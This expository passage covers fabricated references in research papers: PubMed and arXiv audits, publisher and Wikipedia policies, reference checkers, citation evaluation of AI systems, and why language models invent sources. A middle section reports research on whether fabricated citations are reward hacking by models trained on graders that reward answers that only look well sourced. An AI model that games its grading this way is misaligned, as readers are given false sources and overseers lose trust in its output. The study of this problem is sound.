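The other large audit began after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary by Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University. Topaz said in an interview by 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that he had used the chatbot to polish the commentary for a journal. He studies AI and knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked them all, but he missed this one and the journal's editor queried it.

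Topaz and colleagues then examined nearly 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references checked were fabricated, and that they appeared in 2,810 papers. It also reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and in early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277.

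Zhao and colleagues agree about the timing of the rise but estimate far more fabrications. For PubMed Central alone, they put the number of fabricated citations in August 2025 at 8,140, about twice what Topaz found in more than three years. It is fairer to compare rates. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz's team counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper on average, so their rate was roughly 1.3 fabrications per 10,000 references, compared with Zhao's 27.

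| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | A 10 percent sample of recent papers in PubMed Central | Nearly all those in its open-access part |
| References they checked | All that they could extract | Only those with a PubMed identifier |
| What they count | The rise in unmatched references since before language models | Individual references whose titles appear in none of four databases |
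| Fabrications per 10,000 references | 27 (August 2025) | About 1.3 (last quarter of 2025) |
| Main weakness | Other causes of unmatched references may inflate the estimate | Most fabrications may have no identifier |

Most of the gap probably comes from the identifiers. PubMed gives every article it lists a number, and Topaz's team checked only references that included one, which left out 23 percent of references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the software fetched the PubMed record for each number and compared its title with the title in the reference. If they differed, it searched four databases for the cited title and classified the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

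An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so it could enter this audit only if a person or a publisher's software had attached a real article's number to it. Most fabrications presumably had no number and so fell into the 23 percent that nobody checked. If Zhao's rate of 0.27 percent is right and nearly all the fabrications are in that group, about 1.2 percent of the group is fabricated. That is plausible, given that Zhao and colleagues found a higher rate across all of SSRN.

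A commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) made the same point after searching reference lists for works by both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", names that people use as placeholders. The commenter reported more than 300 suspicious articles, including a materials-science paper with at least nine references that the commenter judged to be invented. PubMed does not index that paper's journal, so the audit could not have included it, and any check based on PubMed numbers will miss similar cases. Nobody seems to have verified the 300 articles.

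Topaz's team also had to be much stricter than Zhao's, because they were accusing particular papers. They estimated that 91 percent of the references they flagged were fabricated, which implies around 360 false alarms among 97.1 million references, or about one in 270,000. To keep false alarms so rare, the software had to leave doubtful cases unflagged, and the team did not measure how many fabrications it missed, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

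The Lancet count is best read as a minimum count of cases that a person can look up and mostly confirm. Zhao's estimate is probably closer to the true total, but an editor cannot use it to identify which papers to correct.

The Columbia team has since found the same trend outside medicine. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), they checked 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing and found fabricated references in one paper in 1,600 in 2023 and one in 435 in early 2026. They checked only references with a DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to articles, so the study probably undercounts for the same reason. Fabricated references were also more concentrated than in Zhao's study, with 27 papers containing more than a third of them.

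### arXiv's ban and its cap

In 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear proof that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media reported that this proof could be a fabricated reference or a model-generated note to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, anything the authors submit must meet a further condition. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation".

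Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, justified the ban by saying that if the authors did not check, "we can't trust anything in the paper". One fabricated reference in the introduction may do little harm, but it shows that no author looked at that entry, so a reader may reasonably wonder what else they left unread. Zhao's finding that rejected manuscripts have 4.5 times the usual rate of fabricated citations fits this reasoning, since arXiv's moderators had mostly rejected them for other faults.

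Academics soon objected, and Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) collects several of their complaints. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked what happens if an author can't verify a citation that a co-author can, because the work is too technical for him or in a language he doesn't know. This would be a serious problem for a rule requiring authors to check that each source supports the claim, but an author can confirm that a paper in Japanese exists just by finding its title in a catalogue. Miller's objection to collective punishment is stronger, because a strict reading of the rule would punish all the authors for a reference that one of them pasted in.

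Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI at the Donders Institute, thought a lasting penalty for a single lapse was absurd, particularly for a harmless slip such as a prompt left in a long supplement, though he accepted that false citations were more serious. His argument is strongest for papers with sound results, where a correction would serve readers better than a ban. But arXiv's moderators are volunteers who do not referee papers, and they cannot easily tell which results are sound. Requiring them to weigh the importance of each slip would add to the work that the ban is meant to reduce.

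Since the start of October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count toward the total. Avasthi (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years earlier, and nearly 9,000 requests for support. Gault (2026) describes moderators struggling to keep up.

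Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of science to volunteers' free time, when a researcher using AI and laboratory automation may now get from a question to a result in days. That description is fair. The cap ignores quality, so it holds back a productive and careful laboratory as much as a careless one, while a group with twenty names to submit under can still send forty papers a month. Its merit is that moderators can apply it without having to judge anything. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reported a month later that the cap had sharpened the wider debate about protecting the literature.

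It is unknown whether either measure reduces fabrication. Zhao's data end in August 2025 and the Columbia audits' data end in early 2026, before either rule was introduced. Evidence on milder rules is discouraging. In a 2026 study cited by Zhao and colleagues, He and Bu concluded that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing.

### Journals and Wikipedia

Journals have no common penalty for fabricated references. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles with doubtful references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if the problem affects more than a small proportion of the citations or undermines the manuscript. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. Renee Hoch, its head of publication ethics, said it does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires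 intent, which universities have to investigate.

People disagree more about what to do with published papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of medical journals, argued alongside the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, partly to make other authors more careful. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on the citation's role in the paper. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper in which 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fabricated, but would correct one with a single fabricated reference that has no bearing on its findings.

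Resnik's approach is fairer to readers of sound papers, but it takes much more work because someone who knows the subject has to read the paper and decide which claims depend on the missing source. Bauchner and Rivara's rule needs only a database search. Editors have so far done little of either. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on 98.4 percent of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Many publishers presumably did not know about the problem, so the figure is better evidence about detection than about their willingness to act.

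In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a speedy deletion rule that lets administrators remove a machine-written page without the usual discussion if it shows plain signs, such as references to non-existent works, that no person reviewed it. In March 2026, they banned text written by language models.

The deletion rule narrows the gap in effort, since removing a page that took a minute to generate no longer takes days of discussion. But the rule only covers whole pages. If Tom adds his sentence about vitamin D to an existing article and cites Harmon, Ines still has to establish that Harmon's paper does not exist. The ban is hard to apply because she can't see how Tom wrote the sentence. He would break it by using a model even if he checked every source carefully, but not by misreading Okafor's trial on his own. Ines can still remove the misreading under the ordinary sourcing policy, but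 she has to read the trial first.

### Automated checkers and false alarms

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run automated checks on every reference before peer review. Software can do most of this work, as Zhao's 95.1 percent match rate shows. The trouble is that fabrications are rare, so even a good checker may produce more false alarms than true ones. If *f* is the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the share of those that the checker flags, and *a* the share of real references that it flags by mistake, then

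share of flags that are correct = *f* × *d* / (*f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *a*).

At Zhao's August 2025 fabrication rate for arXiv, 0.39 percent, about 3,400 of the 863,000 references in the NeurIPS illustration would be fabricated. Before the final search of Google Scholar, Zhao's software failed to match 1.54 percent of references. At that rate, a checker would flag about 13,300 of the NeurIPS references. Even if it caught every fabrication, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

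Even so, checking 13,300 flags at five minutes each takes about 1,100 hours instead of 72,000, though a person has to do it. If a conference automatically rejected every flagged paper, it would turn away many honest authors who had only cited an old book or a journal that the catalogues don't cover. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were his team's hardest technical problem, because the software had to distinguish fabrications from typing errors and abbreviated titles. In the later study of science and engineering papers, two experts reviewed 400 flagged references and confirmed 85.8 percent as fabricated, which leaves about one in seven that an editor should not act on.

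Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* letter gave too little detail about its methods. Others in her field would need to know how the team designed the AI system and corrected its errors before relying on the result. The same applies to any checker a journal uses on authors' work, and those authors will want to know how to contest a mistake.

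In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis calls such checks "difficult and error-prone" and would rather change how authors produce documents, so that a model can't easily add a false citation and anyone can easily verify a true one. Commenters on Retraction Watch suggested a simple version of this, in which authors supply a DOI for each work and the publisher fills in the title and names from the official record. An invented work would have no such record. If an author supplied the DOI of a different paper, that paper's title would appear in the list, and a referee might notice that it was off topic. Older books and some smaller journals have no DOIs and would need a separate check.

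### The errors that remain

An author could satisfy almost all of these rules and still cite Okafor for the claim that vitamin D prevents colds. arXiv's ban, the reference checkers and Wikipedia's deletion rule target sources that do not exist, and Wikipedia's ban depends on who wrote the text. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, called fabricated references "low-hanging fruit" and said the bigger problem was AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. "We are far from being able to even detect them", he told Retraction Watch.

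The figures support his point about size. A biomedical paper with 40 references, each cited an average of 1.56 times, contains 62 citations. At the rates Baethge and Jergas found, about ten of these would be wrong, five of them seriously. At Zhao's rate for PubMed Central, there would be about one fabricated reference for every nine such papers. Baethge and Jergas's rates come from papers written by people, mostly before language models, so nobody yet knows whether AI assistance raises or lowers the number of errors.

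Better tools may shift the problem from fabricated references to unsupported claims. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. The tools almost never fabricated a reference, but they sometimes cited real papers for claims that those papers do not support.

Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors and referees spot-check citations against the sources. This advice has circulated for years and the error rate has not changed, but sampling does suit the problem. If 8 percent of citations are seriously wrong and the errors are spread evenly across papers, an editor who checks five citations at random has a 34 percent chance of finding at least one serious error and a 60 percent chance of finding an error of any kind. If one reference in a list of 40 is fabricated,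 five random checks would catch it only one time in eight, so she should use software to look for fabrications. At half an hour per source, five checks take two and a half hours. Checking every NeurIPS submission this way would take about 54,000 hours, and the conference would have to find people who understand the papers well enough to do it.

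## Why do language models invent sources?

Language models probably account for most of the recent rise in fabricated references, and researchers have two main explanations. The first is that the model never learned the reference, so it produces the one that looks most likely. If this were the only cause, fabrication should be more common for obscure works, and larger models trained on more text should gradually stop doing it. The second is that training and grading may reward answers that look well supported. Fabrication should then rise with such training, and more knowledge alone would not end it. Both explanations can be true, since a model may not know a reference and may also have learned to give one anyway.

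### Facts that appear only once

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", but the real title is "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning". ChatGPT also gave the right university and a year that was off by one. Its answer was a good guess at what someone like Kalai might have written.

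The researchers trace errors like this to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur across millions of examples, but it can learn a stranger's birthday only from a passage that states it. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of such facts a model gets wrong just after pretraining is at least about as large as the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimate that if a fifth of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, about a fifth of further observations will be of things missing from the sample.

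The topic of a paper suggests words for its title and names for its authors, but its page numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't infer them. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers. Of the 115 references, 47 percent were fabricated, 46 percent were real but contained errors, and 7 percent were real and accurate. The most common error was a wrong PubMed number, found in more than 90 percent of references. This is what we would expect if the model were guessing the arbitrary details.

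Kalai and colleagues also have a more general argument, which compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and random plausible errors, then sorts them using the model's own probabilities, accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a set threshold. Roughly,

share of the model's output that is wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

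If this test misclassifies 10 percent of references, at least about 20 percent of the references the model writes will be wrong. This approximation requires that wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays and references, and that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. It holds even if the training text contains no errors.

None of this makes fabrication inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result, Xu and colleagues' proof that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have limited use, but it would never invent anything. Missing knowledge therefore explains why a model can't give the right reference, but not why it doesn't decline to give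 one.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (tests used to compare models) they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

Suppose a model's best guess at a reference has a 30 percent chance of being right. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Guessing then earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing pays, as it would at any chance above zero. Now let a wrong answer cost *k* points. Guessing stops paying when

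0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × *k* = 0, which gives *k* = 3/7, or about 0.43.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough, a model scores better on average by declining when it is unsure. With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above *t*. The threshold is therefore 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. The researchers want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in the instructions.

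This only works if the grader can tell a wrong answer from a right one, and looking up references takes time. Suppose the grader checks one reference in ten and gives the other nine full marks. For the same model, the break-even penalty now solves

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.7 × *k*) = 0,

which gives *k* ≈ 13.3. A penalty of half a point would have been enough if the grader checked everything, but with occasional checks it has to be more than 13 points.

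Post-training can create similar incentives. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

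If training is meant to produce sourced answers but rewards ones that only look sourced, fabricated citations are a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what it was meant to measure. A grader who never looks up a reference can't tell whether it is real. Reward hacking doesn't imply any intention to deceive.

### An experiment with 900 questions

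In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the incentive explanation in a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and analysis plan recorded before the experiment began. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned obscure works cited 2 to 49 times, and 100 concerned works that do not exist. Naboulsi searched four databases and discarded any invented work that too closely resembled a real one.

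The main analysis used twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, of three open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developers had released checkpoints of each model from four stages of training. The first is the base model, which has had only pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, preference optimisation trains it towards the answers that raters favour, and a last round produces the final release.

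Every checkpoint answered every question from memory under four prompts. The first was the question alone, and the second added a request for at least two academic citations. The third included a statement that uncertainty was preferable to a wrong citation. The fourth included a request for at least three substantial paragraphs but no mention of sources. Longer answers have more room for references, so Naboulsi used this prompt to separate the effect of length from the effect of requesting citations. Software looked up the citations in the 43,200 answers, and a judge model with web search reviewed those the software could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricating if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

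### What asking for citations did

Asking for citations raised the estimated fabrication rate of post-trained checkpoints from 34.2 to 73.7 percent of answers. In base checkpoints, the rate fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. Length explains only part of the rise, since the rate in post-trained checkpoints was about 28 points lower when they were asked for a long answer than when they were asked for citations.

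The fall in base models is not a sign of honesty, because these models mostly did not follow the request. A base model tends to continue a text rather than follow the instructions in it. One gave a citation in only 5 percent of its answers across all prompts, compared with 76 percent for its final release.

Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, which reduced the gap to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained checkpoints hardly changed. But one of the additions, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent when asked for citations, much as a post-trained model would, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

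The raw rates for the original twelve checkpoints, nine of them post-trained, show how the prompt and the obscurity of the work combine:

| Share of answers with a fabricated citation | Bare question | Asked for two citations | Told uncertainty is acceptable | Asked for a long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure work | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| Non-existent work | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

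When the prompt contains only the question, fabrication rises steeply as works become more obscure, as the missing-knowledge explanation predicts. Asking for citations narrows the gap between obscure and well-known works because it raises the fabrication rate most for the well-known ones. One likely reason is that the prompt requires two references. A model may have learned the famous paper but no second one to cite, and a single fabrication counts against the answer. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, controlling for the number of citations removed much of the effect, but not all.

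In the third column, one added sentence cut fabrication about non-existent works from 55 to 14 percent without adding to the models' knowledge. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop, and it doesn't force a model to invent references.

### The prediction that failed

Post-training greatly increased fabrication. On questions about obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate across all four prompts rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent in final releases. With the three added checkpoints included, it rose from 8.1 to 44.8 percent.

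On twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication grew at about the same pace for obscure works as for well-known ones, and on fifteen they grew slightly more slowly for obscure works. Naboulsi had predicted the steepest rise for obscure works, because a real answer exists but the model probably hasn't memorised it, so the incentive to fabricate should be strongest. The test on twelve checkpoints had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had planned for, compared with 83 percent for the test on fifteen, so the second null result is more informative.

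This counts against the cruder version of the incentive explanation, in which training rewards having references, because that version would predict a rise everywhere. Naboulsi found some support for it by building a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations and had no information about whether they existed. The model scored the final release above the base model in 86 percent of pairs. Among pairs with the same number of citations the figure was 52 percent, so the preference was almost entirely for more citations. This shows that a careless grader would reward more citations, but not that the developers of these models did so.

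The timing of the increase is harder to explain by rewards. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds of fabrication were already about 10 times those of the base model. They rose to 17 times after preference optimisation and stayed there. During supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy examples, and nobody scores the answers it writes. Rewards at later stages can therefore account for only part of the increase, unless the people who wrote or selected the examples already favoured answers full of references.

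### "Possibly, but not proven"

That is Naboulsi's conclusion on whether fake citations are reward hacking. The paper gives instruction-following as the obvious alternative explanation. Post-training teaches a model to do as it is told, so if someone asks for two citations and the model can't look anything up, it will write two anyway, and some will be fake even if training never rewarded fakes. The long-answer prompt does not rule this out. Instruction-following also fits the timing better, because supervised fine-tuning is when a model first learns to follow instructions. To settle the question, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards, for example with and without a penalty for fabricated references, and compare them.

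The study also examined one small model's internal activations. A classifier that read them could distinguish fabricated citations from real ones fairly well, scoring 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at the same task. Some pattern in the activations therefore correlates with fabrication, which may help in building detectors, but Naboulsi does not claim that the model knows a citation is fake.

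Naboulsi, the study's only author, also labelled by hand all the citations used to test the judge model. In a sample of 150, about 78 percent of the citations that the judge flagged as fabricated were fabricated, and it detected about 78 percent of all the fabrications. Naboulsi originally planned to accept every citation that the databases seemed to confirm, but a hand check of 20 found that 8 were fabricated. Naboulsi then had the judge review all such citations that could change a result. Without that correction, the 47.8-point gap would be 33.5 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

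The study used fewer than the 23 checkpoints planned, and Naboulsi noticed this only after seeing the first results. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none was a closed commercial system. The judge checked only whether each source existed, so the study did not measure quotation errors.

### Commercial models answering from memory

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three commercial models on 10 March 2026 with web search switched off. They asked each model for exactly ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions, and told it not to fabricate any. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced which list.

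Seifi and Seyfi found that the three models fabricated 85 references, or 28.3 percent of the total. The rate was 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 27 percent for GPT-5.3 and 50 percent for Grok-4. Another 80 references contained errors, ranging from a typing mistake to the wrong author or journal. Across the three models, about 7 percent of references on managing blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage were fabricated, compared with 50 percent on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once. Missing knowledge might explain the difference if the models' training data covered monitoring less, but each topic had only 30 references, and Seifi and Seyfi treat the comparison as exploratory.

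It is hard to say how much models have improved since 2023, when ChatGPT-3.5 fabricated 47 percent of its medical references. Naboulsi cites a study from the same year by Walters and Wilder, who found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent. GPT-5.3 did worse than GPT-4 had, but recent papers in a narrow specialty are probably a harder test. Three models tested on the same day differed widely, which suggests that a model's release date is a poor guide to its reliability.

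Fifty-four percent of the fabricated references lacked a DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26 percent of the rest. This supports the suspicion that the *Lancet* audit, which checked only references with PubMed numbers, missed many fabrications.

### A bare instruction to cite

Telling a model to cite its sources without giving it a way to find them therefore tends to backfire. In Naboulsi's experiment, this instruction roughly doubled the share of answers from post-trained models that contained a fabricated citation. Models may add these citations because training rewarded answers that look sourced, or simply because they were told to, but in either case the instruction doesn't give them any more knowledge to draw on.

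On Wikipedia, an editor who can't find a source for a sentence has to leave it out. An instruction that only tells a model to cite sources doesn't include that requirement. Seifi and Seyfi's prompt forbade fabrication but also demanded exactly ten references, so a model could not list fewer without violating the prompt. That may be why the ban on fabrication had so little effect, although they did not test a version without the quota.

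Telling a model that it may be uncertain reduces fabricated citations, but it also removes some genuine ones. When Naboulsi stated in the prompt that uncertainty was acceptable, the share of answers with a fabricated citation fell by about two-thirds compared with asking the question alone. The share with any citation also fell, from 68 to 32 percent. By subtraction, the share with citations but no detected fabrication fell from about 34 to 21 percent.

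Anyone who needs real references has to either give the model a way to look them up or check them afterwards. Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can search, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer.

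## How are an AI system's citations tested, and how well do they hold up?

A long answer from an AI system may contain dozens of claims and as many links. Checking them by hand takes hours, so researchers automate most of the work. A short program can check whether a link opens. Researchers usually use a language model, called a judge model, to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim. Scores vary widely, partly because teams run these tests in different ways.

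### From an answer to a verdict

A tester starts by splitting the answer into claims. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. It used a judge model to list every statement that had a link, keeping only one when several took the same fact from the same page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary program to split reports into sentences. When a passage ended with a citation, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If only the last of four sentences came from the source, this method would count three failures where a more selective one might count none.

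The tester then decides which claims need a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs the judge to require a citation for any concrete factual claim, number, comparison or attribution, but not for introductions, transitions or summaries of claims already cited. Du and colleagues had no such step because they looked only at statements with links. A report could therefore score well on their measure while leaving its most doubtful claims unsourced.

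Fetching a cited source can fail because pages disappear and many academic publishers block automated requests. If a tester counted every failed download as a bad citation, systems would lose points for citing paywalled journals. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore has a separate verdict for insufficient material, and its instructions to the judge include the rule "Failed acquisition is not contradiction." Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, avoided the problem by using the copies of pages each system had retrieved while it worked.

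Finally, the judge decides whether the source supports the claim. In *CompareDR*, it also decides whether the available evidence as a whole supports the claim. The two verdicts can differ. For example, if an answer correctly states that skin makes vitamin D in sunlight but cites Okafor's trial, which doesn't discuss this, the citation fails even though the claim passes.

### Recall and precision

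Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that bear on the claim they are attached to. Suppose an answer about vitamin D makes five claims that need support and gives six citations:

| Claim | Citations | Fully supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight | A textbook | Yes | 1 of 1 |
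| Okafor's trial had 600 participants | Okafor | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| In that trial, residents with very low levels had fewer colds | Okafor | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Vitamin D supplements prevent colds | Okafor; a page about vitamin C | No | 1 of 2 |
| Low vitamin D is common in winter | A page about iron | No | 0 of 1 |

The scores are

recall = 3/5 = 0.60, and precision = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

Researchers often combine them into an F1 score, which is low if either one is low:

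F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67) ≈ 0.63.

Okafor counts as relevant to the fourth claim because the trial provides evidence about it, even though that evidence supports only part of the claim. Precision is therefore usually the easier score to raise.

Neither measure accounts for the quality of the evidence. If the answer cited Brandt's survey of health-food customers instead of Okafor for the fourth claim, recall would rise to 0.80, because Brandt drew that exact conclusion. The answer could also reach a recall of 1.0 by leaving out the last two claims, which matters when developers use such scores as rewards in training.

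These measures grew out of work on attribution. Rashkin and colleagues introduced the underlying "According to *P*, *s*" test in 2021. In 2023, Gao and colleagues introduced ALCE, the first benchmark to test language models' inline citations from start to finish. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) credits it with citation precision and recall at the level of single claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports in its literature review that even the best models lacked complete citation support half the time on ALCE's questions asking for plain explanations. The review also describes a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, in which citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, yet the answers scored 4.5 out of 5 for perceived usefulness.

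### How often judge models are right

Hirsch and colleagues compared their judge with people on 50 sentences. Two graduate students independently put each sentence into one of six categories, such as "no issues" or "insufficient citations", and a third settled disagreements. The judge chose the same category for 76 percent of the sentences. It agreed with the settled labels somewhat less than the first two students agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.62 for the judge and 0.71 for those two students. The students were used to reading academic papers but were not experts in the subjects, so they may have missed errors that a specialist would see.

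*DeepFact* (2026) reports that experts also needed several attempts to judge claims in research reports accurately. They were better at auditing verdicts on the claims than at labelling the claims once, and their accuracy reached 90.9 percent after three extra rounds of auditing. An automatic checker reached 83.4 percent on the resulting benchmark, 14.3 points above the best earlier checker built for deep research. These figures measure accuracy in judging whether a claim is true, a broader question than whether one cited page supports it.

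Rao and colleagues describe a test by Li and colleagues of citation-checking software on 6,350 known miscitations from 254 fields. The software was nearly perfect when it could read the cited paper, but its accuracy fell to between 66 and 80 percent when the paper was behind a paywall, as papers supporting scientific claims often are.

Tests built from artificial examples can also overstate how well a checker works. In Yuan and colleagues' study of fabricated references, which Rao and colleagues also describe, GPT-5.2's F1 score fell from 96 percent on generated cases to 33 percent on real ones. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the machine learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker in 2026, rejected papers without review if they had confirmed fabrications, and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

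Judge errors affect more than individual verdicts. Let *r* be the true share of claims that their sources support, *a* the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts by mistake. Then

measured share = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, a system whose true share is 0.60 would score 0.62, because the errors nearly cancel out. But a system at 0.95 would score about 0.87, and one at 0.20 would score 0.34. The judge would score good systems too low and bad ones too high but still rank them correctly, which is a reason to trust one judge's rankings more than its exact percentages.

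### Do the cited pages exist?

In a study published in April 2026, Rao and colleagues used reports that Du and colleagues had collected from AI systems in 2025. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A program requested each cited page and, if it did not load, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If there was a copy, Rao and colleagues concluded that the page had once existed. If not, they classified the link as fabricated.

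| System | Links | Dead links | Dead, with archived copy | Dead, no archived copy ("fabricated") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
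| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The table's rows add up to 23,269 links, but the paper's abstract gives 53,090 for the ten systems. The larger number may include links from some of the 13 other systems in the collection, which Rao and colleagues excluded. The rates in the table don't depend on the larger number. The range of 3.0 to 13.3 percent leaves out the worst cases, because three of the excluded systems appeared to have fabricated all their links. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that those systems had not really searched the web.

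Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research agents fabricate a larger share of their links than models that do a single search (10.7 versus 4.8 percent). But they tested only two such agents, and 73 percent of the agents' links came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent had a lower fabrication rate than six of the eight search models. The data therefore show a problem with Gemini's agent in 2025, but are weak evidence about deep research agents in general. Gemini's agent may have composed some addresses from patterns in pages it had read, while OpenAI's may have cited only pages it had visited, but Rao and colleagues could not check this from outside the systems.

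### Are these rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues count a real page as fabricated if it vanished before the Wayback Machine archived it, which makes their fabrication rates too high. They nevertheless call the rates conservative lower bounds. A footnote in the paper acknowledges the effect, but in a list of reasons why the rates might be too low.

Let *c* be the share of real but vanished pages that the archive holds. The corrected rate is then

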